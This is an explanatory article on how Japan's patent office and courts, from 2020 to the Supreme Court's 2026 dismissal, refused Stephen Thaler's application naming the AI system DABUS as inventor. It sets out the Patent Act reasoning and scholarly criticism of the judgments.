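# Why Japan's courts refused to accept an AI as a patent inventor: the DABUS case, 2019 to 2026

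## Patents, inventors and the DABUS application

On 4 March 2026 the Supreme Court of Japan dismissed the last appeal of Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist who had sought a patent on an invention that, by his account, no human being had made. His application named the inventor as DABUS, an AI system he had built. The Japan Patent Office dismissed the application in 2021, and two lower courts upheld that decision. The Supreme Court's decision made the judgment against him final, according to Japan's Software Information Center (SOFTIC). The case was decided on the fairly narrow ground that, under Japan's Patent Act, the right to a patent arises only when the inventor is a human being, so nobody has a right to a patent on an invention with no human inventor. The courts did not decide whether DABUS could really invent.

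### What a patent grants, and to whom

A Japanese patent gives its owner the exclusive right to work an invention commercially. The right lasts, in principle, until 20 years after the application is filed, and the owner can ask a court to stop an infringer and award damages. As the Intellectual Property High Court (2025) stressed in Thaler's case, a patent is not a natural right. The Patent Act creates it, and it takes effect only on registration, after an application and an examination. The examiner checks whether the invention is new, whether a person of ordinary skill in the field could easily have arrived at it, and whether industry can use it.

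If an engineer at a packaging company works out a better seal for a carton, the seal is the invention and the engineer is the inventor. The company applies to the patent office for a patent, which makes it the applicant, and if the office grants the patent, the company owns it. Ryan Abbott (2021), the lawyer who leads Thaler's legal campaign, points out that businesses own most patents, and the rule that an application must name a human inventor ensures that people like the engineer still get the credit.

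Under Japanese law, a company applying for a patent on its engineer's invention must hold the "right to be granted a patent". This right arises when someone makes an invention, before any patent exists, and normally belongs first to the inventor, who can transfer it. But the right to an employee invention belongs to the employer from the moment it arises if a contract or the work rules provide for this in advance. An employee invention is one that an employee makes in the course of duty and within the employer's line of business. Either way, the engineer remains the inventor and is named in the application and the official gazette.

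Yuichiro Suzuki's slides for the Japan Patent Attorneys Association, *DABUS Case in Japan*, summarise the test for inventorship that Japanese courts had developed in ordinary disputes between people. An inventor must have conceived the technical idea in the patent claims (the problem and its solution) or taken a creative part in giving that idea concrete form. A researcher who only ran the experiments does not qualify.

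A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company or other legal person. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and owe duties, such as owning a house or being in debt. Humans and companies have it, so the packaging company can apply for a patent and own one, although Japanese law does not accept it as an inventor. DABUS, like any machine, has no legal capacity, so it could not apply for a patent or own one, and Thaler never argued that it could. He was the applicant and meant to be the owner, and he named DABUS only as the inventor.

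### From an international filing to a Japanese one

No office grants a worldwide patent, but the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) of 1970 lets an applicant file one international application instead of dozens of separate ones. The applicant designates the member countries where they want protection, and in each of them the application has the effect of a regular national application with the same filing date. Each country then follows its own procedure under its own patent law, and a refusal in one does not bind the others.

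To enter a country's procedure, the applicant sends the national office a translation, the fee and, if the country's law requires it, the inventor's name. The deadline is, as a rule, 30 months from the priority date (the date of the earliest filing on which the application relies). In Japan, the applicant names the inventor in the national document, a standard form with a fee of 16,000 yen. The form must state the applicant's name and address and, separately, the inventor's. If something is missing or wrong, the Commissioner of the Japan Patent Office may order the applicant to amend the form by a deadline, and may dismiss the application if the applicant does not.

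A dismissal of this kind concerns the form of the application. The office made no finding that Thaler's invention was old, obvious or useless.

### Thaler's test applications

The Japanese filing was one of many by Thaler, the founder of a company called Imagination Engines. The Artificial Inventor Project, a group of patent lawyers in several countries, works on the cases without pay. Its *Team* page lists Abbott as the leader and Takeshi Fujita, of the firm Taiyo, Nakajima & Kato, as the lawyer for Japan.

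The campaign began in Britain in 2018 with two applications, one for a container and one for a lamp, both described below. According to The Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent* page, the lawyers chose the British office because it was willing to take a preliminary look at novelty and inventive step before asking who the inventor was. The applicant added DABUS as inventor only after both applications had passed that stage, by the project's account. Their passing is evidence that the inventions looked patentable, but not evidence of who or what devised them, since the examiners had not yet considered that question.

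In 2019 the lawyers combined the two applications into a single international one and took it to 18 jurisdictions. By the project's own count of March 2026, eight have refused it with no further appeal possible: the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Patent Office, Japan, Israel, Australia, Saudi Arabia and Taiwan. Appeals were still open against refusals in Canada, Brazil, South Korea, New Zealand and China, while India and Singapore had yet to decide. South Africa granted a patent in 2021 with DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office checks only the formalities, not the invention itself. The project also counts Germany and Switzerland as successes, on a different theory that still requires a human inventor.

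The project says it named DABUS as the inventor because Thaler had not done the inventing, and because it would be unfair to real human inventors if people took credit for inventive work they had not done. The patent scholar Ichiro Nakayama (2026), in *AIと特許法をめぐる9つの論点*, a survey of nine open issues in AI and patent law, thinks the aim was to raise the problem and provoke debate. He notes that Thaler would have had a better chance of a patent if he had named a human. The two explanations are compatible, and the second fits the pattern of the filings rather well. If Thaler had mainly wanted to sell drinks containers, he probably would not have spent almost three years in the Japanese courts over who could be named as the inventor.

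Thaler also pursued a copyright claim over *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture produced by another of his AI systems. That claim ended in the same week as the Japanese case. The US Supreme Court declined to hear it on 2 March 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026).

### The container and the lamp

Thaler filed the international application in English with the World Intellectual Property Organization in Geneva on 17 September 2019, designating Japan among other countries. Application PCT/IB2019/057809 combines two inventions, as its title shows, "Food container and devices and methods for attracting enhanced attention". The Canadian Intellectual Property Office published the full text as *Food Container and Devices and Methods for Attracting Enhanced Attention* (2020).

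The container is a roughly cylindrical vessel for food or drink. Its wall has a fractal profile, a pattern of pits and bulges with smaller pits and bulges on them. The wall has the same thickness everywhere, so a pit on the outside is a bulge on the inside. The bulges of one container fit into the pits of its neighbour, which would hold a pack of drinks together without a plastic ring or a cardboard sleeve. The wall is flexible, so a squeeze releases them. The uneven surface is easier to grip with a wet hand, and its larger area lets heat pass in and out faster. The application cites an earlier German document that describes interlocking containers, so any novelty would have had to lie in the fractal wall.

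The second invention is a light that flashes in an irregular rhythm, which the application calls a "neural flame". Its suggested use is as an emergency beacon in a place full of other flickering lights. The rhythm comes from a random walk, a number that goes up or down by the same amount at each step, with one step every 300 milliseconds. The crossings of a set threshold generate the light's pulses. The application then fixes how often this should happen by means of a quantity it calls the fractal dimension:

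D = ln(number of crossings) / ln(number of steps)

A light that pulsed at every step would have D = 1. The application specifies a D of about one half, so the number of crossings is about the square root of the number of steps. There are about ten crossings in the first 100 steps, which take 30 seconds, and only about a hundred in 10,000 steps, which take 50 minutes. The pulses therefore come in bunches with gaps of unpredictable length. According to the application, these gaps attract attention because the brain cannot learn the rhythm and tune it out.

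Some of the application is odd for a patent document. The background to the lamp relies largely on Thaler's own papers about neural networks and creative thought, and the text also proposes the flame as a religious symbol. A sceptic might ask how much of the lamp was DABUS's idea and how much was Thaler's, but Japan's Intellectual Property High Court recorded that the parties did not dispute whether an AI had made the invention autonomously.

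### Two separate questions

Whether a machine can produce an invention and whom the law treats as the inventor are separate questions. The first depends partly on what the machine can do and partly on what "invention" means. Japan's Patent Act defines an invention as a "highly advanced creation of technical ideas utilizing the laws of nature", and lawyers disagree about whether "creation" and "ideas" imply a human mind. The second question is about how the Act grants rights, so a court can rule that an AI cannot be an inventor without deciding whether it can produce an invention.

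Nakayama cites an old case showing that an inventor can be missing even when no computer is involved. In 1955 the Tokyo District Court considered a cap for the mouthpiece of an inflatable float. The cap had come out of a factory, and no particular person could be identified as having devised it. The court held that nobody could register it as a utility model, a lesser form of protection than a patent. Although the cap existed, there was no one in whom the right could arise. Nakayama's general point is that protection requires both an invention and an inventor, so if there is no inventor, it makes no difference how one defines an invention.

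In the Japanese judgments, an "AI invention" is one that an AI is said to have made autonomously, with no human inventor. The Intellectual Property High Court adopted the phrase from Thaler's arguments for convenience, and said that using it did not mean an AI's output counts as an invention under the Act. An AI-assisted invention is different and much more ordinary. A research report published by the Japan Patent Office gives the example of a drug that researchers developed more efficiently with the help of AI. Such a drug has a human inventor if someone's contribution meets the usual test, and the DABUS rulings do not bar a patent on it.

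The Supreme Court of the United Kingdom made the same distinction when it ruled against Thaler in December 2023. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the court said it was not deciding whether technical advances made by an autonomous machine should be patentable.

### The Japanese case by date

From the international filing to the last decision the case took almost six and a half years.

- **17 September 2019:** Thaler files the international application.
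- **5 August 2020:** He enters the Japanese procedure as Patent Application No. 2020-543051. In the box for the inventor's name he writes "DABUS, the artificial intelligence that autonomously made the present invention".
- **30 July 2021:** The Commissioner of the Japan Patent Office orders him to put a natural person's name there within two months.
- **30 September 2021:** Thaler replies that the order has no basis in the Patent Act, and leaves the form as it is.
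- **13 October 2021:** The Commissioner dismisses the application.
- **17 January 2022:** Thaler asks for an administrative review.
- **12 October 2022:** The Commissioner, who is also the reviewing authority, rejects the request.
- **27 March 2023:** Thaler sues in the Tokyo District Court to have the dismissal set aside.
- **16 May 2024:** The Tokyo District Court rules against him. He appeals in June.
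- **30 January 2025:** The Intellectual Property High Court dismisses the appeal.
- **4 March 2026:** The Second Petty Bench of the Supreme Court dismisses the final appeal.

No Japanese court ruled on DABUS in 2023. The year in the District Court's docket number, 2023 (Gyo-U) 5001, is the year Thaler brought the suit, though it is easily mistaken for the year of the ruling. Jones Day's *Tokyo Court Holds AI System Cannot Be Inventor Under Patent Law* (2024) gives that year in the Japanese style as R5, for the fifth year of the Reiwa era. The appeal likewise has a 2024 number, although the judgment came in January 2025. Abroad, the Supreme Court of the United States declined to hear Thaler's patent case in April 2023, and he lost in the Supreme Court of the United Kingdom that December.

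## 2020 to 2024: the patent office's refusal and the Tokyo District Court judgment

In August 2020, Thaler named DABUS as the inventor in the national document and, as the Intellectual Property High Court noted, enclosed a separate statement that an AI had made the invention autonomously. The patent office therefore knew from the start that the entry was deliberate. For the next four years, he and the Japanese government argued about whether he could keep DABUS as the named inventor.

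### The order to name a human being

Thaler's application failed the formality check. This check comes before any examiner considers novelty or inventive step, the requirement that the invention not be obvious to a skilled person.

Article 184-5 of the Patent Act governs this check for international applications. Paragraph 1 lists what the national document must contain, and a ministerial regulation makes every item a formal requirement. Paragraph 2 lets the Commissioner order an amendment, and paragraph 3 lets the Commissioner dismiss the application.

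The Commissioner sent the order, dated 30 July 2021, on 3 August and gave Thaler two months from that day to respond. According to the Administrative Complaint Review Board's *国際特許出願却下処分に関する件* (2022), an advisory report on the dismissal, the order listed two defects: the named inventor was not a human being, and Thaler had not paid the 14,000 yen fee. On 30 September he paid the fee but refused to change the name. He replied that nothing in the Patent Act prohibited naming an AI, and asked the office to withdraw the order and proceed to substantive examination.

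Thaler could plausibly have named himself as the inventor. Shoichi Kidana (2025), an emeritus professor at Waseda University, suspects from Thaler's research record and papers that he created the inventions himself using fractal theory, according to the case note *発明者をAIとする出願書類の方式上の適法性に関する事例*. By Thaler's account, however, naming himself would have been false, and it would also have ended the test case.

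The Commissioner dismissed the application on 13 October 2021 under Article 184-5(3). The fee had been paid by then, so the inventor's name was the only remaining ground for dismissal. No examiner in Japan had looked at the container or the lamp, and the office did not publish the application, as the patent lawyer Tetsuo Ikuta points out in his case note *AIが生成したとする発明について、発明者にAIの名称を記載した出願を却下した特許庁の処分が適法であるとした地裁判決事例* (2024).

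### The administrative review

Thaler asked for an administrative review in January 2022. Before ruling, the Commissioner had to consult the Administrative Complaint Review Board, a body outside the patent office. A three-member panel of the Board advised on 12 September 2022 that the dismissal was lawful, and the Commissioner rejected Thaler's request a month later.

The Administrative Complaint Review Board reasoned that the right to be granted a patent arises first in the inventor, so the inventor must be someone able to hold that right. It also described inventing as a factual act, something a person actually does, and concluded that an inventor must be a human being. It cited the wording of the form only as further support for this reading.

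Thaler's best reply was that the owner of an AI should be treated like the employer of a human inventor. Under Article 35(3), the right to an employee's invention can belong to the employer from the start, so Japanese law already has inventors who never hold the right themselves. The Board answered that Article 35(3) is only an exception to the rule that the right starts with the inventor. An AI has no legal capacity, so it has no right to pass on to its owner. In the Board's view, Thaler could not succeed without a systematic revision of the Patent Act.

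The analogy shows that the inventor and the first holder of the right can be different. But Article 35(3) requires an employee, and Thaler had no provision that let a machine take the employee's place.

### A new theory in court

In March 2023 Thaler sued the State in the Tokyo District Court. He had argued in the administrative review that DABUS was the inventor and so should be named in the inventor field. In court, he argued instead that an AI invention has no inventor within the meaning of the Act, so the applicant need not name one. Thaler said that applicants name the inventor to protect the inventor's right to recognition, which a machine does not have. An applicant could therefore, in his view, write "not applicable" or draw a diagonal line through the field, and the words about DABUS in his application were unnecessary but harmless. The Tokyo District Court's judgment, *出願却下処分取消請求事件*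 (2024), contains the full arguments.

He still had to show that an AI's output could be an "invention" and that somebody held the right to it. The Patent Act defines an invention as a "creation of technical ideas", and he argued that neither part of this definition requires a human mind. He read "technical idea" as a repeatable means of solving a problem, and "creation" as excluding only the discovery of something that already exists. Because he had built DABUS and controlled access to it, he claimed the right himself under a Civil Code rule that lets a possessor in good faith keep the fruits of a thing, such as the apples from an orchard.

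Thaler also warned that a refusal would lead companies to name an employee as the inventor rather than give up patents on valuable inventions made by their AI. Such an application would be misappropriated, since neither the employee nor the company would hold the right to be granted a patent. The office is supposed to refuse misappropriated applications, but if it granted a patent by mistake, only the true holder of the right could ask for its invalidation on that ground. An AI invention has no true holder, so the patent might stay in force with nobody able to have it invalidated.

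He also raised the concern that, if the output of an AI is not an "invention", an examiner might be unable to cite it against a later application, and someone could then patent a thing that an AI had already made public. This danger looks small, because Nakayama finds broad agreement among Japanese specialists that an examiner can take AI output into account when judging novelty and inventive step, though they disagree about which reading of the Act allows this.

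The State replied that the Act's definition of an invention goes back to the German jurist Josef Kohler, who described an invention as a creation of the human mind. It also argued that a patent is a powerful exclusive right and that Japan's legislature had never decided to grant one for the products of machines. The State said that Thaler was really arguing for a new law.

### The Basic Act and its critics

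The court ruled for the State on 16 May 2024. Its reasoning takes up little more than three of the judgment's 27 pages and starts with the Intellectual Property Basic Act of 2002, a framework law on national intellectual property policy. Article 2(1) defines intellectual property by a list that begins with inventions, devices, new plant varieties, designs, works and "other things produced by human creative activity". Because inventions are listed as an example of such things, the court concluded that the Basic Act treats an invention as something a human being makes.

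This argument depends partly on the Japanese particle *no*. The Basic Act joins the list to the general phrase with *sono ta no* ("and other"). In careful legal drafting, *sono ta no* makes the listed items examples of the general phrase, while *sono ta* alone treats them as separate from it. Thaler objected that drafters do not keep the two apart. Article 27 of the Copyright Act uses *sono ta* between "make into a film" and "adapt", although filming a story is one way of adapting it. He also argued that lawmakers meant the Basic Act's definition to be broad, since it covers the discovery of natural laws with industrial uses, and that they wrote "human" only because nothing else was inventing at the time.

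The Tokyo District Court answered that lawmakers had not contemplated AI inventions when they wrote the Basic Act or the Patent Act, and that it would read the text literally. This answer is rather weak, because if lawmakers weren't thinking about machines when they wrote "human", they did not choose the word to exclude machines. But the court also reasoned that if lawmakers had never considered AI inventions, judges could not work out suitable rules for them by interpretation.

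Several scholars think the court should not have relied on the Basic Act. Nakayama doubts that it can guide the interpretation of the Patent Act, because it has little force as a legal norm, and cites case notes by Miyawaki and Aichi and an article by Tamura on the same point. The lawyer Seto (2025) sees the court's use of other statutes as evidence that the Patent Act contains no express definition of "inventor". The lack of a definition probably explains why the judges looked to other statutes, but they did not need to, because the Patent Act itself offered two better arguments.

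### The name on the form and the holder of the right

Article 36 requires an ordinary patent application to state the applicant's *shimei* or *meishō*, but the inventor's *shimei* only. A *shimei* is the full name of a human being, while a *meishō* is the name of an organisation. The court inferred that the Act presupposes a human inventor. Article 184-5, which applied to Thaler's international application, makes the same distinction.

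Ikuta considers this the natural reading, and adds that the Japanese word for "inventor" ends in a character that normally refers to a person. The wording is good evidence of what the legislature assumed, but it does not fully answer Thaler's argument in court. He was now arguing that an invention without an inventor needs no name in the inventor field, and no longer insisted that DABUS had a *shimei*.

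Article 29(1) is a greater obstacle for him. It provides that the "person that invents" an invention may obtain a patent for it. The court reasoned that this person must be able to hold the right to be granted a patent. An AI has no legal personality and cannot hold any right, so the words must refer to a human being.

The requirement of legal capacity rules out DABUS, but it does not by itself show that every inventor must be human, since companies can hold rights too. Thaler noticed this gap and argued that Japanese lawyers exclude companies as inventors only because they read Article 29 together with the rules on employee inventions. He may well be right, but he still needed Article 29 or some other provision to give somebody a right to an invention that no person had made, and he could not point to one. His appeal to the Civil Code's rule on fruits also failed. The court said that the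 rule might settle who may collect the fruits, but that it could not identify the inventor behind the patent right.

The court then considered what would follow if an AI could be an inventor. The Patent Act offers no basis for deciding whether the inventor would be the AI itself, the owner of the rights in its software, the owner of the rights in the hardware, or whoever had exclusive control of it. The Act's test for inventive step also refers to a person of ordinary skill, and the court was unwilling to apply a standard meant for people directly to AI.

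These difficulties are probably best seen as supporting arguments. Kidana treats them as a secondary ground, and Japan's summary of the judgment for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) omits them. The inventive step problem is also less serious than it sounds. Nakayama argues that in many fields the skilled person can already use AI as an ordinary tool, so examiners can raise the standard without a new statute.

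The court also rejected Thaler's argument from international law. Article 27(1) of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, provides that patents "shall be available" for inventions in all fields of technology, which Thaler took to include AI inventions. The court said the article is about what can be patented and does not oblige any country to accept an AI as an inventor.

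### The question the court left unanswered

At the start of the judgment, the court said the only issue was whether an "invention" under the Patent Act must come from a human being, but it concluded that an "inventor" must be a human being. Nakayama points out this mismatch, which Aichi had also noticed. The court never decided whether the Patent Act's definition of an invention requires a human creator. Nakayama suspects that it turned to the Basic Act instead because the word "human" appears there and not in the Patent Act's definition.

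Thaler would have lost even if the court had accepted his whole argument about the word "invention", because there was no inventor in whom the right to be granted a patent could arise. Ikuta, Kidana and Nakayama all accept the holding that an inventor must be human. In January 2025 the Intellectual Property High Court reached the same result based on the Patent Act's rules on the right to be granted a patent.

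The gap affects how broadly one reads the judgment. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie take it to hold only that an applicant cannot name an AI as the inventor, and warn against reading it as a ruling that AI inventions are generally unpatentable. Their reading fits the wording, but it would help an applicant in Thaler's position very little. If no human made the invention, the applicant cannot truthfully name an inventor, and the application fails before anyone considers whether it describes an "invention".

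The court avoided the question of whether the Act's definition of "invention" includes inventions an AI makes autonomously. Many of the experts consulted for the Japan Patent Office's *AI発明の保護に関する調査研究報告書* (2026), a study of how to protect AI inventions, thought that it does, contrary to the State's position.

### The court's remarks on new legislation

The judges described Thaler's practical concerns as well worth hearing, but thought the legislature should address them. They said the rules for AI inventions should come out of a national debate and a democratic process, and should fit with Japan's other rules on AI.

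The court also suggested that the legislature might well give AI inventions a different patent term from the present one, because an AI's creative abilities differ from a human's. It did not say whether the term should be longer or shorter. Nakayama mentions one possible argument for a shorter term, which is that 20 years may be too long if AI makes inventions plentiful, since patent law assumes that they are scarce.

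At the end of the judgment, the court returned to the practical concerns and noted that the State had chosen not to answer them in detail, although the court's timetable had allowed for a further reply by 6 November 2023. The judges said their ruling did not mean the concerns were unfounded, and they urged Japan to consider legislation and reach a conclusion as soon as possible.

Ikuta finds it unusual for a lower court to go this far in remarks that were not necessary to the decision. Suzuki calls the judgment "a very Japanese-style decision" because the court kept to the wording of the statutes and left everything else to the legislature. Both descriptions seem fair, since the court was cautious about existing law but quite open about wanting a new one.

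Kidana would have liked the court to be bolder. Kidana argues that if AIs begin to invent autonomously and no statute follows, it would be too rigid for courts to keep rejecting applications on form alone, and judges might be expected to fill the gap themselves. It is doubtful that the court could have done so here, because giving Thaler a patent would have required it to decide who owns an AI's invention, and it found no basis in the Act for making that choice. Kidana also acknowledges, in the judges' defence, that it may have been too much to expect such a ruling in a case brought as an experiment.

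## January 2025: the Intellectual Property High Court's reasoning

Thaler appealed to the Intellectual Property High Court, a special branch of the Tokyo High Court, and lost on 30 January 2025. The three judges, with Hibiku Shimizu presiding, agreed with the Tokyo District Court that the patent office had acted lawfully, but for different reasons. The District Court had started from the Intellectual Property Basic Act. The High Court did not mention that Act in its reasons and relied instead on the Patent Act's rules about the right to be granted a patent.

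The District Court had asked whether an "invention" must come from a human being, and then gave an answer about inventors. The High Court instead asked whether the inventions that patents protect must come from human beings, and answered without deciding what "invention" means.

### The derivation

The core of the argument takes up less than two pages of the court's English translation. It has six steps:

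1. A patent right exists only because the Patent Act creates it. The same is true of the right to be granted a patent.
2. Only two provisions say how the right to be granted a patent arises and who holds it first. Article 29(1) says that a "person that invents" may obtain a patent. Article 35(3) makes an exception for employee inventions, where the right can belong to the employer from the start.
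3. Both provisions presuppose a human inventor. The person in Article 29(1) must be able to hold the right, and so must have legal capacity. Article 35 counts companies and governments among the employers but not among the employees, so the employee who invents is always a human being.
4. The Act's rules on documents presuppose a human inventor too. They ask for the applicant's *shimei* or *meishō* (the name of a human being or of an organisation), but for the inventor's *shimei* only.
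5. No other provision gives the right to anyone. The Act also has no procedure for granting a patent on the basis of some other right, or for granting one when the named inventor is not human.
6. An AI invention therefore gives rise to no right to be granted a patent, and the office cannot grant a patent for it.

The District Court had based its argument about names on the application form. The High Court found the same pattern in five places: the ordinary application, the national document, and three kinds of notice in the official patent gazette. It holds even for employee inventions.

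The Japanese text of Article 35, as quoted by the Intellectual Property High Court, clearly lists employees, company officers, and national and local public servants, all of whom are people. The English translation can be misread as including "a national or local government" in the list of employees.

Thaler had noticed that the District Court's reading of Article 29, which required an inventor to have legal capacity, did not rule out companies as inventors. The High Court also filled this gap, using Article 35 and the rules on names, though the gap made no difference to Thaler's own application.

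The court inferred the limit to human beings from Articles 29 and 35 and from the rules on names. It did not rely on the definition of an invention in Article 2(1), which it accepted does not explicitly cover who the inventor is.

The High Court only needed to show that the legislature had never given anybody a right to what a machine invents, and the text of those provisions is fairly plain on that point. The objection that the drafters were not thinking about machines was a fair criticism of the District Court's use of the Basic Act, but it is weaker here because the High Court did not need to show that the legislature meant to exclude machines. Nakayama finds little disagreement among Japanese scholars about the High Court's result.

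### Silence in the Patent Act

Thaler replied that Article 29(1) specifies who may obtain a patent but does not rule out a right arising when an AI invents something. He repeated his point that excluding companies as inventors requires Article 35(3) as well. No similar provision deals with AI, so he argued that the law did not exclude AI inventions.

The court answered that because the Patent Act creates the right to a patent, Thaler had to identify a provision under which that right arises. The absence of a ban on patenting AI inventions was not enough. The Act has no provision saying that the right arises for an AI invention, or who would hold it.

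This is probably the strongest part of the judgment. "Whatever the law does not forbid is allowed" is a sensible rule for what people do with their own time and property, but not for patents, which restrict everyone else. If Thaler held a patent on the fractal container, a drinks company that later came up with the same container wall independently would need his permission to use it in products sold in Japan.

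The Act's lack of a rule on who would hold the right to a patent for an AI's invention matters just as much. To rule for Thaler, a judge would have had to choose one of the possible holders identified by the District Court without any guidance from the Act.

Thaler also compared Japan's law with foreign statutes. He said that the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand expressly limit first ownership of the right to the inventor, and that the United States limits who can apply. Japan's Act has no such provisions, so he concluded that it has no such limits. The court only repeated that, on its reading, the Act does contain the limit, which is a weak answer. But the comparison does little to help Thaler, because even if Japan has no express limit on first ownership, he still needs a provision that gives him the right.

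### The fruits of a machine

Thaler thought the Civil Code's rules on "fruits", which he had already invoked in the District Court, were such a provision. He relied on the rules for owners and on those for possessors in good faith, which Article 205 extends to people who exercise a property right other than ownership.

The District Court had dealt with this briefly. The High Court gave several reasons for rejecting it:

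- An invention is information, and the content of a property right in information has to come from the Patent Act or another specific statute.
- An AI is not a tangible object, so nobody can own it in the Civil Code's sense.
- Even if a person who uses an AI is exercising a property right under Article 205, the right to be granted a patent is not a fruit. The Code recognises two kinds: the products of using a thing as intended, and the money or other things received in exchange for its use.
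- No provision makes a right to be granted a patent arise from an AI invention, so there is no such right for anyone to collect.

*AI as an Inventor of Patents* (Yabe, 2025), a commentary by a Japanese lawyer, explains the ruling mainly by the point about tangible objects. That seems to be one of the weaker reasons, because the computers that run DABUS are tangible and Thaler could own them. He had also invoked Article 205 because it covers more than ownership, and the court had to answer that argument separately.

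The last reason is much harder to rebut. An orchard's apples exist regardless of the law, so the Civil Code only has to settle who owns them. The right to be granted a patent, however, exists only if the Patent Act creates it. Nakayama makes the same criticism of Thaler's claim, arguing that the Civil Code cannot assign the right to anyone when the Patent Act, its source, has not created it.

The court added that the content of a property right in an AI is still an open question. Its ruling did not stop Thaler from making or selling the container, but it gave him no way to stop others from doing so.

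### The duty to grant patents

Thaler argued that a country breaks the TRIPS Agreement if it excludes AI inventions from patent protection. The Japanese translation of Article 27(1) says only that patents "are granted", but he pointed out that the English text uses "shall", which normally expresses a duty. The next two paragraphs of the article list what a country may exclude, such as inventions contrary to public policy and methods of diagnosis, and AI inventions are not on the list.

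The court replied that TRIPS does not define "invention". It added that until recently AI had not been able to invent autonomously, so one could not read the agreement as requiring protection for AI inventions.

The point about timing is not very persuasive by itself. Patent treaties regularly apply to technology that nobody foresaw, and the words "all fields of technology" seem meant to cover it. The missing definition of "invention" is a better reason, since it leaves each country some room to decide what counts as one. But it fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the judgment, because the court declined to decide whether an AI's output is an "invention" under Japanese law. If Japan later accepts that it is, the missing definition will be a weak answer to Thaler, and Japan would have to rely on the District Court's view that the article does not deal with who can be an inventor.

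The State also observed that courts in several WTO members had refused to accept an AI as an inventor. These rulings are some evidence of how members understand their duties, though the courts were mostly interpreting their own patent laws.

### The name as an optional entry

Even if AI inventions could be patented, Thaler had to explain why he could leave out the inventor's name. He repeated his argument about the inventor's right to recognition, and on appeal he added examples to show that the patent office did not always enforce the naming requirement strictly. The office had registered a patent whose inventor had no surname, and its examiners had substantively examined applications that named a company as the inventor.

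The court was not persuaded. It said that a person without a surname obviously need only give the name they have. The office had let through applications naming companies because it overlooked the defect, and that oversight did not make the required entry optional.

Thaler also cited a European Patent Office decision to argue that a duty to name the inventor may not apply when there is no human inventor. The court replied that the decision interpreted a different treaty, and that the office had ruled in the same decision that only human beings can be inventors.

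Thaler's stronger argument was that the office had dismissed his application at the wrong stage. Under Article 49, an examiner can refuse an application after examination because the applicant lacks the right to be granted a patent, but this is not a listed reason for dismissing an application at the formality check. He argued that by insisting on a human name, the office had turned a rule about a form into a new condition for getting a patent.

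The court answered that Thaler had wrongly assumed an AI invention could otherwise get a patent. Since it could not, the rule about the form took nothing away from him. This is logically sound, but it makes the argument about the form depend entirely on the earlier argument about the right to a patent. Nakayama notes that although the dispute was formally about a defect in the paperwork, both courts in effect ruled on the substance by holding that only a human being can be an inventor.

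The court rejected Thaler's complaint about unequal treatment for the same reason. Article 14 of the Japanese Constitution guarantees equality under the law, and Thaler said that the office had denied him an examination while granting one to the applicants who had named companies as inventors. The court held that if the Act assumes human inventors, the name on the form must be a human being's, and that Thaler's argument assumed the opposite. It could have added that the office applied to Thaler the rule it meant to apply to everyone, and that failing to apply it to other applicants did not exempt him.

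### False inventors and patents that nobody could cancel

Thaler's warning that companies would name an employee as the inventor of what their AI had invented is more troubling.

The court described falsely naming a person as the inventor as one of the problems of a law that does not contemplate AI inventions, but said that making the name optional would not solve it. That is correct as long as AI inventions remain unpatentable. A company that honestly left the field blank would be refused because it had no right to a patent, while one that wrote in an engineer's name would probably get its patent. The incentive to lie would go away only if the honest company could also get a patent, and the court considered that a matter for legislation.

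It then pointed to two safeguards in existing law. An examiner can refuse a misappropriated application, and a company sued for infringement can defend itself by arguing that the patent is invalid.

Both are less useful than they sound. Nakayama thinks an examiner would be unlikely to notice the problem, since nothing in an ordinary-looking application would reveal it. The defence in an infringement suit helps only a company that the patent owner has already sued, and it leaves the patent on the register, so other competitors still have to worry about it. A rival that wanted to use the carton seal but suspected that no human had invented it could either go ahead and hope to win the lawsuit or stay out of the market.

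Such a rival would normally ask the patent office to invalidate the patent for everyone, but if the ground is misappropriation, Article 123(2) lets only the true holder of the right make that request. The court accepted that for an AI invention there might be nobody who could make it. It said the law had simply not anticipated this situation, and that this was no reason to read the Act differently.

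Scholars have since suggested ways to close this gap without new legislation. Nakayama would treat the patent as a breach of Article 29(1), because no right arose under that article. Any interested party can seek invalidation on that ground, and anyone can file an opposition.

In *AIと特許法* (2026), an article on inventions made by AI, Takeshi Maeda favors letting any interested party bring the request if no true holder exists, a solution the legal scholar Aichi had proposed earlier. The legislature restricted who can complain of misappropriation so that the true holder would have a chance to take over the patent, and if there is no true holder, the restriction protects nobody. However, as Nakayama says, the text of Article 123(2) contains no such exception. Maeda acknowledges that Nakayama's own proposal fits the text more easily.

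Both proposals are sensible, but no Japanese court has tested them. The Japan Patent Office's study found no Japanese judgment on AI-created inventions other than the DABUS case.

They also do not help anyone discover the lie. Maeda notes that a person who hides an AI's role may be committing the crime of obtaining a patent by fraud. That threat works only if somebody finds out. Nakayama considers a duty to disclose the use of AI, but doubts that it would be effective in Japan, which has nothing like the American discovery procedure that forces parties to hand over internal documents. Some companies told the Japan Patent Office's researchers that even their patent departments could not always get accurate information from inventors about their use of AI.

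Nakayama also reports a view that false naming has not yet become a visible problem. This is only mildly reassuring, because successful false naming would go undetected.

This objection survives the judgment better than Thaler's others. The court was right that a gap in the rules on invalidation cannot create a right to a patent. But the gap is real, and the ruling makes it matter more, because an applicant who discloses that an AI made the invention fails the first check, while one who conceals it is likely to pass.

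### Can an AI's output be an "invention"?

The court said it did not need to decide whether an AI's output falls within the Act's concept of an invention. Thaler had cited four Supreme Court judgments, from 1953 to 2000, to argue that the concept depends on the thing invented, not on who invented it. In the 2000 judgment, about a method of breeding yellow peaches, the test was whether a skilled person could repeat the method and get the intended result. The High Court replied that these cases concerned technical completeness and the use of natural laws, and that nobody in them had disputed who the inventor was. It added that even if Thaler was right about the word "invention", there was no procedure for granting him a patent.

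The court said outright that it was not deciding whether the definition of "invention" in Article 2(1) requires a human inventor. But it also concluded that the "inventions" for which patents may be granted are only those with human inventors. Maeda concedes that this conclusion could be read as defining "invention", but he takes it to be about who can hold the right and considers the definition still open. Nakayama and the Japan Patent Office's study read the judgment the same way. Given the court's statement, this is clearly the better reading.

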